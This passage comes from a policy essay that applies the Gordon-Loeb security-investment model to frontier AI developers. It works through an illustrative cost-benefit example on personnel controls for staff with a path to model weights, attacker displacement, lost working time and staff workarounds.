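The nuclear dispute produced counts of assets but no way to decide how many were worth protecting. Two accounting researchers, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, published a simple model of that kind of decision in 2002. It has four main quantities:

- λ, the loss if a breach happens
- t, the chance that someone attempts an attack
- v, the vulnerability, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds without further spending
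- z, the amount the company spends on extra security

Spending reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds from v to a lower value, S(z, v). The company's expected loss without extra security is v × t × λ, and it chooses z to make the net benefit as large as possible:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. That point depends on S, and Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S. In both, spending has diminishing returns, and the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

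The result is easiest to see when each extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk. Let x be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending prevents. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then ln(x)/x. If x is 1 or less, security is too ineffective to be worth buying. If x is 100, security is so effective that the best amount is only 4.6% of the expected loss. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e when x equals e (about 2.72).

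The ceiling depends on diminishing returns, in the sense that no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a function relating spending to risk could satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions and still justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the share could approach 100%. Suppose a control costs $150 million, does nothing until it is complete, and then removes nearly all of a $200 million expected loss. It is worth buying, although it costs 75% of that loss.

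Some security measures for frontier models may also do little until they are complete. For example, a weight enclave may protect little while one connection is unguarded. The 37% ceiling is therefore a useful check on a budget of many small improvements, but a poor reason to reject a large project that works only when finished.

Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include losses that fall on people outside the company. A company considers only its own losses when it chooses its security spending, z, but the best level for society also depends on everyone else's losses. With the same functions, the ceiling on that level is 37% of the combined expected loss. If a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, society's ceiling is ten times the developer's. This supports Nevo's argument that developers underinvest in security, and it gives legislators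 a reason to require more security than developers would choose.

### A worked example with 5,000 staff

The figures in this example are all assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. A frontier developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 950 have a path to protected assets. Personnel controls such as vetting, monitoring and secure equipment cost $20,000 per person each year. Covering the 950 costs $19 million a year, and covering the other 4,050 adds $81 million.

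For a rough comparison, the Pentagon estimates that the extra controls at CMMC Level 3 would cost a larger company an average of about $10 million a year over the first three years. That is a little over $10,000 a year for each of the 950 people, though the controls apply mainly to systems, not staff.

If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the extra $81 million pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.81 percentage points ($81 million divided by $10 billion). If the loss to society as a whole is $100 billion, the cut needs to exceed only 0.081 percentage points.

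Whether the controls can achieve such a cut depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 2% without the controls. Suppose also that nine-tenths of that risk involves the 950 and the rest involves other staff, perhaps because the access records contain mistakes or because someone introduces a spy to a better-placed colleague, and that the controls prevent half of the thefts involving each group.

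| | 950 staff with a path | Other 4,050 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of controls | $19 million | $81 million |
| Cut needed to break even at a $10 billion loss | 0.19 points | 0.81 points |
| Cut needed to break even at a $100 billion loss | 0.019 points | 0.081 points |
| Cut achieved under these assumptions | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Yearly value at a $10 billion loss | $90 million | $10 million |
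| Yearly value at a $100 billion loss | $900 million | $100 million |

Covering the 950 is clearly worthwhile at either loss. Covering everyone else has a net cost of $71 million a year if the loss is $10 billion, but a net benefit of $19 million a year if it is $100 billion. The Gordon-Loeb ceiling gives a similar answer. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, so the developer should spend no more than about $74 million on security of every kind, which is less than the $100 million it would cost to cover all 5,000 staff. If the loss is $100 billion, the ceiling is about $736 million, which doesn't rule out covering everyone.

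The result at $100 billion depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the risk involves the other 4,050 staff. If the share were 5%, covering them would be worth $50 million a year, less than it would cost. The spot checks suggested earlier for people outside the covered list would also help a developer estimate this share.

It also doesn't have to choose between full controls and nothing. Suppose basic training and login keys that resist phishing cost $500 a head and achieve a fifth of the benefit of the full controls. For the other 4,050 staff, this costs about $2 million and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 0.02 percentage points, which roughly breaks even at a $10 billion loss and is worth $20 million at $100 billion. Giving them the full controls would cost another $79 million and cut the chance by a further 0.08 points, worth $80 million at the higher loss. Once everyone has the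 basic controls, extending the full ones to the whole company therefore has almost no net benefit, even on society's figures. Grading the controls, as nuclear plants now do for equipment, matters more here than whether the boundary contains 950 people or 5,000.

Section 1513 of the US defence law directs the secretary to weigh slower AI development against the reduction in security risk, and a calculation like this would show which assumptions the answer depends on. The hardest assumption to agree on would be the size of the loss. A developer can estimate what losing its lead over competitors would cost, but a $100 billion loss to society has to represent events such as a major cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, and there is no record of stolen weights leading to such losses.

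### Displacement, lost time and workarounds

The example treats the chance of an attack as fixed, as the Gordon-Loeb model does, but attackers respond to defences. If engineers become harder to bribe or deceive, an attacker may try the help desk, a supplier or another developer. Suppose a third of the thefts that the controls on the 950 would have prevented succeed through other staff instead. Those controls then cut the yearly chance of theft by 0.6 points rather than 0.9. At a $10 billion loss, that reduction is worth $60 million, still well above the cost of the controls.

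The shift also strengthens the case for a wider boundary, because it raises the risk involving the other 4,050 from 0.2 to 0.5 points. Halving that risk is worth $25 million if the loss would be $10 billion, which is less than the $81 million cost, but $250 million if the loss would be $100 billion, which is more. If attackers move to a supplier instead, covering more of the developer's own staff won't help. If they move to a competitor, the developer is safer but society may not be, which is a reason to apply the rule to all frontier developers at once.

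Lost working time weakens the case for covering the 4,050 staff. If the controls take 15 minutes of each person's day, the lost time equals 127 full-time jobs. At $300,000 a job, that adds $38 million and brings the yearly cost of covering these staff to $119 million. That is more than the $100 million that covering them was worth at the higher loss in the original example, where attackers do not move.

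Delays to the 950 could cost even more, because that group includes the researchers whose work determines how fast the company advances. If each of them lost one hour of every eight-hour day, and a person's full working time was worth $1 million a year, the cost would be about $119 million a year, more than the $90 million benefit at a $10 billion loss. A developer would then have good reason to move as much work as possible out of the strictest zone before tightening the rules inside it. Security can also save time, since a stolen model or sabotaged training run would interrupt research.

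Strict rules can also create the risks they are meant to prevent. A researcher who has to wait two days for permission to open a document may keep a private copy, and a finance team that can't share a spreadsheet may send it through personal email. Each workaround puts material where the developer can't monitor it. Workarounds also make theft harder to recognise, because uploads to a personal account, like those Linwei Ding made at Google, stand out less when many honest colleagues do the same. A developer can look for workarounds by tracking requests for exceptions and how long staff wait for approval, and by asking staff which rules they find impossible to follow.
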